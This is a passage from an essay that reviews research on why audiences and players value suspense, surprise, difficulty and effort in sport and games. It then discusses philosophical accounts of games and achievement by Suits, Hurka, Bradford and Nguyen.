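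Simonov and colleagues found that when suspense was one standard deviation higher, viewers were 0.27 percentage points less likely to leave during a round. Suspense had no detectable effect on whether people joined. This is the pattern we would expect if suspense itself keeps people watching, because only people who are already watching know the score. The lack of a detectable effect on joining also makes word of mouth an unlikely explanation. Surprise had no detectable effect on leaving or joining.

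A difference of 0.27 percentage points means that 27 fewer of every 10,000 viewers leave, but the effect accumulates over many rounds. Simonov and colleagues compared the most and least suspenseful of the games that lasted all 30 rounds. Their model predicts that the audience would grow by 101 percent during the most suspenseful game and 79 percent during the least, so the most suspenseful game would end with about 13 percent more viewers. The difference in predicted growth is 9.2 percent of the full range of audience growth across 30-round games.

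*Within-game uncertainty of outcome and the demand for professional basketball on television* (Solow, Reilly and von Allmen, 2024) found modest effects of uncertainty during nationally televised NBA games, mostly near the end. The model predicts this timing. A tied game is highly uncertain in the first quarter, but no single basket changes either team's chances much. In the last minute, each basket can nearly settle the result. If viewers wanted only uncertainty, they would have as much reason to watch a tied first quarter as a tied last minute.

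In *Suspense and Surprise in European Football*, Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson (2025) compare suspense and surprise with pre-match uncertainty. They used data from 790 televised Premier League matches to test how each relates to a match's average audience, controlling for player quality, the teams playing and the importance of the match. Pre-match uncertainty had no detectable effect. A 1 percent increase in suspense was associated with a 0.042 percent larger audience, and a 1 percent increase in surprise with a 0.050 percent larger one.

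These effects are small. A match with twice the suspense of another would have an audience about 3 percent larger, and twice the surprise would make a similar difference. By comparison, showing a match on BT Sport instead of Sky Sports cut its audience by more than half at the start of the period.

The studies also differ on whether suspense or surprise matters. Simonov and colleagues found an effect of suspense but not surprise. When Flepp and colleagues put both in the same regression, surprise remained statistically significant and suspense did not. Suspense and surprise tend to rise together, so 790 matches may be too few to separate their effects. Surprise in football also comes largely from goals, so its apparent effect may only reflect that people like goals.

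### Whether this explains the attendance results

People who buy tickets have to choose a match before they can know how suspenseful it will be, and the odds don't help them much. Flepp and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 men's matches in Europe's top five leagues and found that the gap between the two teams' chances of winning had a correlation of only −0.39 with suspense and −0.18 with surprise. Pre-match balance therefore accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in suspense and 3 percent in surprise. When they simulated 10,000 matches between equal teams that score half a goal each on average, total suspense ranged from 0.49 to 7.97, even though the odds were the same every time.

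So spectators could love suspense and still show little interest in the odds. But this can only be part of the explanation. Balanced matches are more suspenseful on average, and fans presumably know that, so fans who value suspense should prefer balanced matches at least slightly.

The effect may be too small for an attendance study to detect. Among men's clubs, Bayern Munich had the least suspenseful matches, averaging 4.24 compared with 5.80 for the Bundesliga as a whole. If German viewers respond to suspense as English ones do, this difference would reduce the audience for a Bayern match by a little over 1 percent. Bayern's famous players could easily make up for that loss.

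Flepp and colleagues also suggest a less convincing explanation, that uncertain matches create suspense while predictable ones leave more room for surprise, so the two effects could cancel out. An upset is more surprising when there is a strong favourite, but it is also rarer. In their data, matches with a clearer favourite had slightly less surprise on average. But surprise rose in some of their simulations when one of two equal teams became a little better at scoring, so the two effects may sometimes partly offset each other.

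Ely and colleagues also allow for fans who want their team to win, by treating a win as an extra benefit on top of suspense and surprise. Like the simpler formula for a fan who wants both a win and some doubt, this version can explain the peaks in the attendance data but not the valleys.

The behavior of people who are already watching is also limited evidence about why others stay at home. Twitch viewers who have joined a *Counter-Strike* tournament presumably like the game, and by the later rounds the least interested have left. Suspense may keep such people watching without attracting anyone new. Simonov and colleagues' model predicts that total viewing would rise by 1.3 percent if Twitch showed people the score before they joined, but it assumes that people choosing a broadcast would respond to suspense as existing viewers do.

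Continuing to watch a match is also different from enjoying it. A supporter whose team is 4–0 up may happily turn off the television ten minutes early, like Pascal's spectators, who have had enough once they have seen the victory. Another supporter may watch a 1–0 lead to the end and hate every minute. Someone judging by audience figures would conclude that the second match was better. Ely and colleagues accept that very high stakes can spoil the entertainment, citing the wait for the outcome of surgery. Flepp and colleagues measure suspense for a neutral viewer, so they can't tell whether it feels different to a devoted fan.

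### When people already know the ending

In the model, revealing everything at once leaves the least suspense and surprise possible. So if suspense and surprise make a story enjoyable, giving away the ending should make it much less enjoyable. Leavitt and Christenfeld tested this in *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011) with 819 students and 12 short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie and Anton Chekhov. Each student read one story as written, one after a separate paragraph that gave away the ending, and one with such a paragraph built in as the opening.

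Readers preferred stories that a separate paragraph had spoiled. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rating rose from 6.60 to 7.29 for mysteries, from 5.79 to 6.20 for stories with an ironic twist, and from 5.03 to 5.50 for literary stories. Spoilers within the story itself made no detectable difference to ratings.

Ely and colleagues suspect that students who saw a separate spoiler guessed what the experimenters were looking for and adjusted their ratings. That could explain why separate spoilers raised ratings, but not why built-in ones didn't lower them. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers of the built-in versions still expected more at the end, because stories don't usually reveal everything on the first page. If so, the built-in spoilers may have left some suspense.

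Later experiments did not consistently repeat the result. Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum found in 2015 that readers generally rated unspoiled short stories as more fun, moving, suspenseful and enjoyable, according to the University of Maine's *Spoilers aren’t all rotten, they can enhance thrills for some moviegoers*. Their later work on film and television found only small effects that depended on the circumstances. Levine and Raines (2025), in *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, gave 326 students three stories with surprise endings. They spoiled one by revealing the plot and another by explaining its theme, and neither kind of spoiler significantly affected enjoyment. According to *The effects of spoiler types on audience immersion*, a study of viewers' heart rates, video spoilers generally helped people understand and become absorbed in what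 they watched, though individuals can react very differently.

These experiments suggest that not knowing the ending matters less to readers than the model implies. They are weaker evidence about sport. The students had no stake in these short stories, and Ely and colleagues expect little suspense when people don't care about the outcome. Readers can also enjoy a story's characters and language after they know the ending. A football match offers skill and spectacle too, but the result is probably a larger part of why people watch.

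### When the direction of the news matters

The formulas treat a rise in a team's chances and an equal fall as equally exciting. *The Thrill of Gradual Learning* (Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 125 students. Each student chose one of three boxes on a screen and won $10 if it held a prize. The student also decided whether the computer, which opened the boxes a minute apart, would open the chosen box first or last.

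Suppose there is one prize. If the computer opens the student's box first, the chance of winning goes straight from 1/3 to 1 or 0. If the student's box comes last, the computer starts with another box. The student's chance falls to 0 if that box holds the prize and rises to 1/2 if it is empty. When there are two prizes, opening another box first either guarantees the student a win or reduces the chance from 2/3 to 1/2.

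The suspense formula gives waiting a value of 0.57 and finding out at once a value of 0.47, whether there are one or two prizes. The surprise formula also gives waiting the higher value in both cases. But of the students with a clear preference, 61 percent chose to wait when there was one prize, and only 41 percent when there were two. Adding a desire to win to the formulas doesn't explain this difference, because the order of the boxes doesn't affect who wins. About a third of the students would not change their choice even for 50 cents.

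Gul and colleagues think that people give extra weight to the best moment along the way. With one prize, waiting gives them a chance to get their hopes up, even if they then lose. With two prizes, waiting can't raise their hopes higher than a win would, and it may worry them first. In sport, this could mean that an underdog's supporters enjoy a close match more than the favourite's supporters do, although both groups' beliefs move by the same amount. The experiment had no opponents or effort, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a real contest.

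### Live and recorded viewing

Live sport may be popular partly because people like watching things live, and not only because the result is still open. The McCombs School of Business' *Online Viewers Prefer Livestreams to Recordings* describes five experiments, with 3,500 participants, that suggest this. They compared reactions to live and recorded online performances. In some cases everyone saw the same video, and only their belief about whether it was live differed. In one experiment viewers felt 7 percentage points more connected to the performers when the video was live, and in another they enjoyed the live version 5 points more.

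Most of these performances were music, with no winner to wait for. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Why we love watching the Super Bowl live*, Alixandra Barasch, one of the researchers, says the effect did not depend on surprise or suspense and occurred even with fully scripted performances. She attributes it to a sense of being present with the people on the screen.

Live viewers seem to feel connected mainly to the performer rather than to a crowd. In one experiment, the effect of watching live was stronger when people believed that nobody else was watching, and the effect was weaker when they couldn't see the performer's face. The experiments didn't include any contests, so they don't show that suspense is unimportant in live sport.

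A recorded match would provide a better test. Under the model, a recording has exactly as much suspense as the live broadcast for a viewer who doesn't know the score. If that viewer still enjoys the live broadcast more, uncertainty about the result cannot explain the difference.

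## Difficulty and effort as separate sources of enjoyment

A close match is usually also hard to win, so people who seem to enjoy suspense may partly be enjoying watching someone do something difficult. To separate suspense from difficulty, researchers need some performances that are difficult but unlikely to fail, and others that are easy but could well fail.

### Watching a difficult performance

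Chou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What makes an action sequence enjoyable to watch?*, generated runs of a game based on Flappy Bird, in which the player makes a bird jump through gaps between pipes. In their version, the bird is a fish and software plays the game. They trained three simulated players with different amounts of visual and timing error. They measured a course's difficulty by how often these players crashed on it. The danger of a run depended on how soon a simulated player would be expected to crash from the same positions, so a fish that keeps skimming the pipes is in danger even on an easy course.

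The researchers took six flight paths and built four courses around each, one for each combination of low or high difficulty and low or high danger. The fish therefore made exactly the same movements in all four courses. Each of the resulting 24 clips shows the fish passing ten pipes in ten seconds without crashing.

In the study, 864 Americans each watched four clips. One group of 288 rated how much they enjoyed each clip, another how difficult the course looked, and a third how much danger the fish seemed to be in. Enjoyment had a correlation of 0.68 with judged difficulty but only 0.11 with judged danger, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because the ratings came from different people, the correlation with difficulty can't be due to viewers who give everything high marks. Noisy ratings don't explain the weak correlation with danger, since viewers agreed about danger even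 more than they agreed about difficulty. But with only 24 clips, a moderate effect of danger could have gone undetected.

Nearly half the participants mentioned something related to danger when they explained their ratings. Chou and colleagues suggest that people may be wrong about what makes them enjoy a performance. That is possible, but if the count covers all three groups, a third of the participants had just been asked to rate danger, which made them likely to mention it.

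The experiment's main weakness is that the harder courses, which had gaps at very different heights, also made the fish swoop further. Viewers rated the paths with larger swoops as both more difficult and more enjoyable, so they may have enjoyed the swooping rather than the difficulty. Their judgments of difficulty also partly reflected danger. When they compared a dangerous run on an easy course with a safe run on a hard one, they split almost evenly over which was more difficult.

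Danger in these clips may also have produced little suspense, in the sense that a viewer's beliefs about the outcome could soon change. A viewer who had seen the fish survive three times may not have expected it to crash the fourth time. The clips also had no rival and no team to support. A football fan watching a defender clear the ball off the goal line has much more reason to care about danger than someone watching a fish for ten seconds.

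### Playing close games

Players have a reason to dislike difficulty that spectators don't have, since players are the ones who fail. Abuhamdeh, Csikszentmihalyi and Jalal (2015), in *Enjoying the possibility of defeat*, tested whether players nevertheless prefer close games. As Jarrett (2015) describes in *Why the risk of losing is more fun than an easy win*, they asked 72 undergraduates to play Speed Slice, a sword-fighting game on the Wii console. The students thought they were playing against the console and that its difficulty changed at random, but their opponent was a researcher hidden nearby, who had practised enough to control how close the score was. The researchers sometimes interrupted play to ask the students how they felt.

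Students playing a game felt most competent when they were far ahead and felt the most suspense when the scores were close. They enjoyed the game most when they were slightly ahead. They enjoyed wide leads less than close scores despite feeling more competent, and suspense statistically accounted for the difference in enjoyment.

In a second study, other students played Speed Slice and another game, Duel, twice each. The researchers arranged for each student to win one game easily both times and the other narrowly both times. When the students could choose which game to play again, 69 percent picked the one they had narrowly won. They were choosing between games, not opponents, but they could expect a closer contest in the game they had narrowly won. Those who chose the easy game tended to be more worried about performing well.

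The students in the second study never lost, so the result is better evidence about close wins than about defeat. In *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023) also point out a weakness in the method. A human opponent can't control the score precisely, and one who knows the experiment's purpose may influence the result without meaning to.

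In this small test, the students enjoyed games that a hidden researcher, playing as their opponent, had deliberately kept close, so players can enjoy a contest that only seems genuine. Like Pascal's gambler with his scripted evenings, they might still have minded the deception if they had discovered it.

*The Importance of Challenge for the Enjoyment of Intrinsically Motivated, Goal-Directed Activities* (Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi, 2012), an earlier survey of online chess players, separated the strength of the opponent from the closeness of the game. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) reports that these players most enjoyed facing opponents rated somewhat higher than themselves. They also preferred games in which the two sides had captured pieces of similar value, regardless of who won or how far apart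 the ratings were. A player usually loses to a stronger opponent, so these players most enjoyed games slightly harder than those with the most uncertain results. The study was observational, however, and people who seek out stronger opponents may enjoy chess more anyway.

Even if players did prefer exactly even contests, it wouldn't follow that they like uncertainty. Deterding and colleagues describe a formula from the psychologist John Atkinson, who thought that people want to succeed at things because success makes them proud:

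motivation to try = M × p × (1 − p)

M is how much the person cares about success in general, and p is the chance of succeeding. The value of the success is 1 − p, because Atkinson assumed that success is worth more when it is less likely. The product p(1 − p) is also Humphreys and Zhou's measure of a game's uncertainty, so motivation and uncertainty both peak at an even chance. But people in Atkinson's theory don't enjoy uncertainty. They want to achieve something difficult, and they accept an even chance of failing because easier successes are worth less and harder ones are too unlikely.

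### When players prefer easier games

Other experiments have found that players like a game better when it is easier. Lomas and colleagues used Battleship Numberline, an online game that teaches children to estimate numbers. A child might hear that a submarine is at 20 on a line from 0 to 100, then click where 20 should be. The researchers randomly varied target size over 10,478 sessions, most during school hours. Children hit the smallest targets 29 percent of the time and the largest 63 percent of the time. With the largest targets, they made about a third more attempts and played 18 percent longer.

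Players still fail often at a success rate of 63 percent, so the game may never have become too easy in this experiment. The researchers therefore ran a much larger experiment with targets covering up to 40 percent of the line, a size they expected to bore people. In almost all cases, players still stayed longer when the game was easier. They also learned most slowly in the versions that kept them playing longest.

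But Battleship Numberline has no opponent, no winner or loser, and no table of high scores. A child who misses gets a splash and a correction. These results show that children will leave a number exercise when they keep getting it wrong, but they are weaker evidence about how a chess player responds to losing to a good opponent. Children in a classroom may also keep playing a game they don't much enjoy, because the alternative may be another exercise.

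*Is difficulty overrated?* describes later experiments with more than 20,000 play sessions of an online educational game. When the game assigned the difficulty without telling players, the easiest levels kept them most motivated. When players chose their own level, moderately difficult levels were the most motivating. Choosing a challenge may make it more attractive, but the children who chose harder levels may also have been keener or better at maths. In another of the experiments, close games increased motivation. So players may dislike failing often and still like a close finish, which would explain why some studies seem to show a benefit from difficulty and others from ease.

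Cutting and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a board game called *Explorers vs Owls*, in which each side collects coins. The opponent was a program that aimed for a particular final score instead of trying to win. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and assigned 311 adults to one of three versions, in which the program aimed to lose by 15 coins, draw, or win by 15. After two full games, participants answered seven questions about enjoyment and could play again without further pay.

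| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Players who lost | 0% | 63.3% | 94.1% |
| Average enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Players who chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

None of the differences in enjoyment or in playing again was statistically significant. Cutting and colleagues also found a small correlation between winning and playing again, which they say broadly fits the idea that easier games are more engaging. But the version that everybody won had the lowest percentage of people playing again, which seems to suggest the opposite.

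This result conflicts less with the Wii study than it seems to. Abuhamdeh and colleagues found that people most enjoyed being slightly ahead, but most players in the balanced version of *Explorers vs Owls* narrowly lost, and hardly anyone finished slightly ahead. The game was also new to the players and lasted only a few minutes, so novelty may have made all three versions fun.

Players may also enjoy improving. Deterding and colleagues argue that people enjoy doing better than they expected, which can happen at any level of difficulty. In an "Idle" game the player's income keeps growing faster, and in a "Soulslike" game the player finally beats a monster after dozens of deaths. The program in *Explorers vs Owls* prevented this by playing better whenever the human did. The typical player's margin changed by no more than one coin between the first game and the last. If players want to improve,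 all three versions were equally disappointing in that respect.

Cutting and colleagues know of only five earlier studies that measured difficulty objectively for each player and measured enjoyment or engagement separately. Four of them are the chess study, the Wii study and the two on educational games. In the fifth, children being taught to read were equally engaged whether they succeeded 60 or 80 percent of the time. In most other studies, researchers ask players whether a game was too hard or well balanced. This is nearly circular, because few people would call the game they enjoyed most "too hard".

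### Effort as a cost and as a source of value

Difficulty is a property of the task, and effort is what a person puts into it. People usually try harder at harder tasks, but someone who thinks a task is hopeless may stop trying. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) makes this distinction while reviewing why people both avoid effort and seem to value it.

The evidence that people avoid effort is strong. Rats learn to avoid the arm of a maze that takes more work, and people choose the less demanding of two mental tasks when both pay the same. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes earlier experiments in which people did this even when the tasks took the same time and carried the same risk of error. Some people would rather endure physical pain than make a mental effort.

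People tend to value things more when they have worked for them. They like a group better if it was hard to join, and they are less willing to part with money they have earned than with a windfall. The best-known example is the "IKEA effect", named by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely in 2012. People will pay more for an object they have successfully assembled than for the same object assembled by an expert. But someone who builds a shelf also learns how it works and can be proud of having made it, so the effort itself may not be why they will pay more.

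Inzlicht and colleagues write the expected value of making an effort as:

expected value = sum of (chance of each outcome × its value) + value of the effort itself

Effort can add value through the outcome or through the work itself. In the first version, effort makes the outcome matter more, so a prize worth V becomes worth V + w × effort × V, where w is how much weight the person gives to effort. If the prize is worth 10, the effort is 4 and w is 0.1, the prize is worth 14 to the person who worked for it. A loss of 10 likewise feels like a loss of 14, so hard work makes defeat worse. In the second version, effort adds its own reward, minus the burden of the work, whatever the outcome.

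Most of the evidence concerns the first version, and it mostly covers what people feel after they have made the effort, when they may be persuading themselves that it was worthwhile. Self-persuasion is a less plausible explanation for animals, yet rats, starlings and even locusts seem to prefer food they have worked for. Researchers who study animals suggest instead that effort is unpleasant, so the food that follows seems better by contrast. If the same is true of people, players could enjoy a victory more because it was hard-won, even though they would have preferred to avoid the effort.

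Some evidence supports the second version too. Mountaineers say they value climbing because it is so hard, although Inzlicht and colleagues call this anecdotal. Rats and children rewarded for working hard at one task also work harder at others, which suggests that effort itself has become rewarding through its association with rewards. In *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models*, a quarter of participants kept sorting numbers when it earned them no extra money. Some said the task was interesting, and others said they wanted to stay in practice or didn't want to sit and wait. Only the first reason is close to enjoying the task, and even that is not quite the same as enjoying the effort.

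Some people who seem to like effort may choose difficult tasks partly because they are better at them. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports two experiments in which participants strongly preferred the easier task overall, though some chose the harder one at times, especially when it paid more. How much the harder task slowed people down helped predict who did this.

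The effect of effort also depends on who benefits and on what else is available. In *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, working for a reward seemed to make it more valuable when participants kept it but less valuable when it went to someone else. But people give more to a charity when the fundraiser is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic. They are less keen to join the run if there is an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues think effort feels pointless when people can see that it is unnecessary. *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value* (Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman, 2025) proposes a model in which effort can raise the value of an outcome, lower it, or do both at different levels of effort.

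### Judging other people's work by its effort

People also judge the quality of other people's work by the effort that went into it. In 2004 Justin Kruger and colleagues reported that people rated a poem more highly when told that the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4. They found the same for paintings, and called this habit the "effort heuristic".

The finding has only partly replicated. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports that Ziano and colleagues tried to repeat the first two experiments in 2023. They confirmed the second but not the first, and a revised attempt at the first gave mixed results.

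Effort can also count against a work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied how information about effort affects judgements of drawings by ordinary people rather than professionals. They report an "effort-derogation effect", the reverse of the usual tendency to value work more when it took more effort. One plausible reason is that an amateur who spends a month on a simple sketch seems to lack talent, rather than seeming dedicated as a professional might after a month on a painting.

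The idea matters more now that AI can produce pictures in seconds. For *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues surveyed 70 people, most of them students, about human and AI-generated creative work. About 73 percent said they would pay more for the human work. But the question compared a human work with visible effort to a similar AI work with no visible process, so those who would pay more may have valued the effort, the human maker, or both.

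Sultana and colleagues also conclude that visible effort improves people's opinion of AI-generated work to some extent. They give no figures, and they didn't ask people to rate AI work with and without evidence of how it was made. Their closest question was an open one about whether AI creators should show more of their process in future. The survey suggests which signs of effort people notice. Respondents most often chose videos of the work being made, ahead of the time spent on it, and chose mistakes less often.

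### How to tell whether people value effort itself

If effort is only a sign of quality, it should stop mattering once people know the quality. Suppose a potter offers two bowls that look the same and have passed the same strength tests, and buyers learn that one took two hours to make and the other twenty. A buyer who uses effort only as a clue to quality has no reason to pay more for the second bowl, while a buyer who values effort itself still does. Art is harder to test this way because people can always suspect that the painting that took longer has some merit they missed. A researcher could avoid this problem by having everyone rate the same picture, then telling them how long it took and asking what they would pay.

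The experiment should also vary whether a potter or a machine made the bowl. If buyers pay extra for twenty hours of a potter's work but not for twenty hours of machine work, they care specifically about human effort. If they pay extra for any bowl made by a person, however quickly, then Sultana and colleagues' respondents may not have been paying for struggle.

For players, the two versions of the formula make different predictions about failure. Researchers could give people tasks that need more or less effort, secretly adjust them so that everyone has the same chance of success, and look at those who fail. If effort only makes outcomes matter more, the people who worked hardest should be the most disappointed. If effort is rewarding in itself, they should still have found the attempt rewarding, and might be readier to try again. The easier task would have to be interesting too, or people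 might choose the harder one to avoid boredom. *Explorers vs Owls* comes close to this design, but it changed people's chances of winning and didn't measure how hard they tried.

Another test is to make some of the effort unnecessary. Suppose one potter needs twenty hours because the shape is difficult, and another needs twenty hours to make a simple bowl because his wheel keeps breaking. Someone who values effort as such should value both potters' hours equally. Most people would probably give the first potter more credit, which would suggest that they value overcoming difficulty that is part of the work itself.

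## Whether overcoming difficulty is good in itself

Experiments can show that people value effort, but not whether they are right to value it. Pascal would have said that a gambler who loves the struggle has only found a good distraction. Philosophers who think that overcoming difficulty is good in itself often argue from games, because players make things hard for themselves on purpose.

### What it is to play a game

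Most of this debate relies on a definition by the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts:

- The player aims at a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game. A golfer tries to get a ball into a hole, and a sprinter tries to cross a line before the others.
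- The rules forbid the most efficient way to reach that goal. The golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in the hole. The runner in a 200-metre race may not cut across the infield.
- The player accepts these rules because they make the activity possible.

The player's attitude matters because people often use inefficient means unwillingly. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about what makes games valuable. Hurka, whose half builds on Suits's definition, gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer isn't playing a game, because he would use the machine if he could.

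Suits also distinguished winning a game from reaching its goal. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he points out that nobody can describe winning without referring to the game. A golfer who carries the ball to the hole and drops it in has won nothing. So people who want to win have a reason to refuse the easiest way of getting the result, even if they don't care about struggle. This reason doesn't rule out every guaranteed win, because a player whose opponent secretly loses on purpose breaks no rule and still gets the winning score.

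Suits thought his definition covered all games. Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, agrees with critics that some games, such as children's make-believe, have no real obstacles, and treats the definition as describing one important kind of play. The argument from games holds even if the definition covers only that kind.

### The argument from games

Hurka uses the definition to explain why games are valuable. Step by step, the argument runs:

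1. The goal of a game is often worthless in itself.
2. Playing a good game well is still valuable in itself, apart from any pleasure it gives.
3. So the value must come from the way the player reaches the goal.
4. The rules make that way difficult, and the difficulty is what gives it value.
5. So achieving something by difficult means is good in itself.

The goals of games are often worthless. Nguyen says he doesn't go to the basketball court after hours with a ladder to pass the ball through the hoop. Players may earn money or fame by winning, but the position of the ball is worth nothing on its own.

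The claim that playing well is valuable in itself needs more support. Hurka points out that Canada has given hockey players the highest rank in the Order of Canada and that Britain has knighted footballers. But countries also honour entertainers, so these awards might be thanks for the pleasure players have given millions of people. And even if people admire the play itself, they could be mistaken about its value.

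The claim that difficulty is what makes games valuable is also open to question, because the rules of a game create opportunities for skill, beauty, tension and company as well. In rock, paper, scissors, the rules make winning harder by forbidding players to wait and see what the opponent throws. But the game still isn't challenging, and Hurka thinks that playing it has little value. Like a coin toss, it can be very uncertain without being much of a contest. The example doesn't prove that the game has little value because it lacks difficulty, though, since it has hardly any skill or beauty either.

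Hurka therefore gives reasons for valuing difficulty that don't depend on games. One is that difficulty largely explains which successes count as achievements. Tying a shoelace usually isn't an achievement, but it can be for someone with a disability. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale.

He also offers a simple way to add up the value of an achievement. Each goal that a person reaches, other than by luck, is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber reaches a summit by setting up two camps, and sets up each camp by making two trips with supplies. Each of the four trips is worth 1. Each camp took two trips, so it is worth 3. The summit took two camps and four trips, so it is worth 7. The total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, while seven unrelated goals would be worth only 7. If a storm stops the climber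 just below the top, the total loses the summit's 7 units and falls to 10.

Hurka calls this model artificial, but it shows how someone can value both winning and struggle. In the model, success adds a lot of value, and it adds more when it took many steps. He applies the idea to the baseball player Pete Rose, whose team won the 1975 World Series. Hurka says that even if Rose's opponents played as well as he did, Rose's play was better in itself because his team won. Rose seems to have loved the struggle as well. Near the end of the sixth game, which his team lost, he told an opposing coach that it was the greatest game ever played, whoever won.

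On Hurka's account, uncertainty about the outcome adds no value to an achievement. To exclude lucky successes, he even defines achievement as reaching a goal that one justifiably believed one would reach. Taken strictly, this definition would also exclude an underdog who beats a champion by playing brilliantly, if she had good reason to expect to lose.

Hurka finds a further good in the player's attitude. If difficulty is good, then loving it for its own sake is good too, just as it is good to be pleased by another person's happiness. A golfer who plays only for money accepts the rules, so he is playing golf, but he misses this second good. The argument assumes that difficulty is valuable, so it gives that claim no independent support.

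### Laundry, marathons and natural talent

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the theory in her book *Achievement*. She defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. The product can be worthless, like being at the top of a mountain, but the process must be difficult, so getting there by helicopter would not be much of an achievement. An underdog's success can count, because a competent person can succeed against long odds, but winning the lottery doesn't, however small the chance.

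Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise capacities characteristic of human beings, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. On her account, acting competently exercises reason and doing something difficult exercises the will.

If overcoming difficulty is good in itself, then drudgery seems to be valuable. Washing all your clothes with a washboard would be very difficult, but few people think they have any reason to do it. Bradford replies that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better versions, and that hobbies show what people find worth doing for its own sake. She adds that most of us have more valuable achievements to pursue than washing clothes by hand.

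That explains why a busy person should use the washing machine. But on Bradford's view, someone with a free afternoon and nothing better to do would still have some reason to use the washboard. Like the potter's broken wheel, a washboard adds work that takes little skill. Baking gives people something to be good at, so the hobby supports only the narrower claim that overcoming difficulty is good when it takes skill.

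Hurka can avoid this result because his model can give little value to achievements that repeat the same task. But then he has trouble with the marathon, one of Bradford's main examples, which consists mostly of similar steps. He admits he isn't sure what purely physical difficulty contributes, or why people admire weightlifting and boxing but not pie-eating contests.

Bradford's theory instead has trouble with people who find hard things easy. A virtuoso violinist may play an extremely complex piece with little effort. Bradford answers in the book that the piece is still difficult for violinists in general, which explains why we call the performance an achievement. But in her theory the value comes from actually using the will, and the virtuoso hardly uses hers, so a student who struggled through the same piece would seem to gain more. The virtuoso may have made the effort earlier, during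 years of practice, but a child prodigy might not have needed those years. Hurka's model doesn't have this problem, because the piece has the same number of parts whoever plays it.

Bradford's theory therefore fits the marathon better, while Hurka's better fits the prodigy. A good game usually demands both effort and complex skill, so we can't tell from the value of games which kind of difficulty matters.

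People can also overcome difficulty in pursuit of terrible aims. Few people would say that a genocide was any better for having been hard to carry out. Hurka suggests that anyone troubled by this can hold that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral. This narrower claim still covers games, but it means that difficulty isn't good in every setting.

### Whether something else explains the value

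One can accept that good games are valuable but deny that difficulty is the main reason. Tasioulas argues in his half of the paper that the primary good in games is play, rather than achievement. Nguyen emphasizes the beauty of action. A chess player who finds an elegant way out of a trap can enjoy both the move itself, as a spectator would, and having found it. A climber whose abilities are only just enough for a route may feel a harmony with the task that an easy route couldn't give her. In these cases, difficulty matters only because it makes the experience possible.

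In a review of Nguyen's book, Hurka (2022) agrees that such experiences have worth, but doubts that they explain as much of the value of games as difficult achievement does. Suppose a player wins a long match that has no moments of grace, and takes little pleasure in it. Someone who thinks the win was still worth the effort can't be valuing the beauty of the struggle, while anyone who disagrees should side with Nguyen.

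Nguyen also objects that if difficulty is what makes games good, people should usually do something difficult and useful instead, such as trying to cure cancer. Hurka accepts a version of this. He thinks we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, whose equally hard work did great good. Nguyen replies that useful tasks are often far too hard for us or very dull, while a game designer can fit the obstacles to human abilities. In *Defending Games*, he adds that games can be valuable for achievement, beauty, education or fitness, as long as the value has some special relationship to the struggle against obstacles. If he is right, struggle can be essential to games without being good in itself.

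### Whether the struggle has to be real

Hedonists, who believe that only pleasure is good in itself, have a simpler explanation. They think hard games are often better, but only because they are more fun. This fits the psychological evidence quite well, since some players enjoy easier games and others enjoy harder ones.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you wanted. You could feel as if you were climbing Everest while you lay in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't want to spend their lives this way. If they are right, something matters besides how life feels. Hurka thinks people in the tank lack a connection to reality, because their beliefs about the world are false and they never reach any of their goals.

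A hedonist can reply that people refuse the machine for other reasons. They may worry that it will break down, or they may not want to leave the life they know. One way to check is to suppose you learned that you had been in the tank all along and could leave for a real life you knew nothing about. If you would rather stay, familiarity may matter more to you than reality. The hedonist can also say that real success usually brings more pleasure than imaginary success, so people have learned to want the real thing and still want it in a story where it would bring no more pleasure.

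These replies make the refusal weaker evidence against hedonism, but they don't show that refusing is a mistake. People learn to care about their friends partly because friends are pleasant company, but few would conclude that pleasant company is all that matters in a friendship.

The same question arises about contests. Imagine two boxers whose careers are identical as far as either can tell. The first beats opponents who are trying to win. The second beats opponents whom gangsters have paid to fall down convincingly, and he never finds out. For a hedonist, the two careers are equally good for the boxers. Hurka would have to say that the second boxer never did what he thought he had done. On Bradford's theory, the answer is mixed, because the second boxer trained and fought with as much willpower as the first but did not win through his own competence.

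A struggle can be real even inside a machine. If a computer shows you a chess problem and you find the solution, you have solved it, even if the board is an illusion. Nozick's experience machine could also make you feel that you had solved a problem when nobody had solved anything, and that is what defenders of achievement have reason to reject.

### Wanting to win without wanting a guaranteed win

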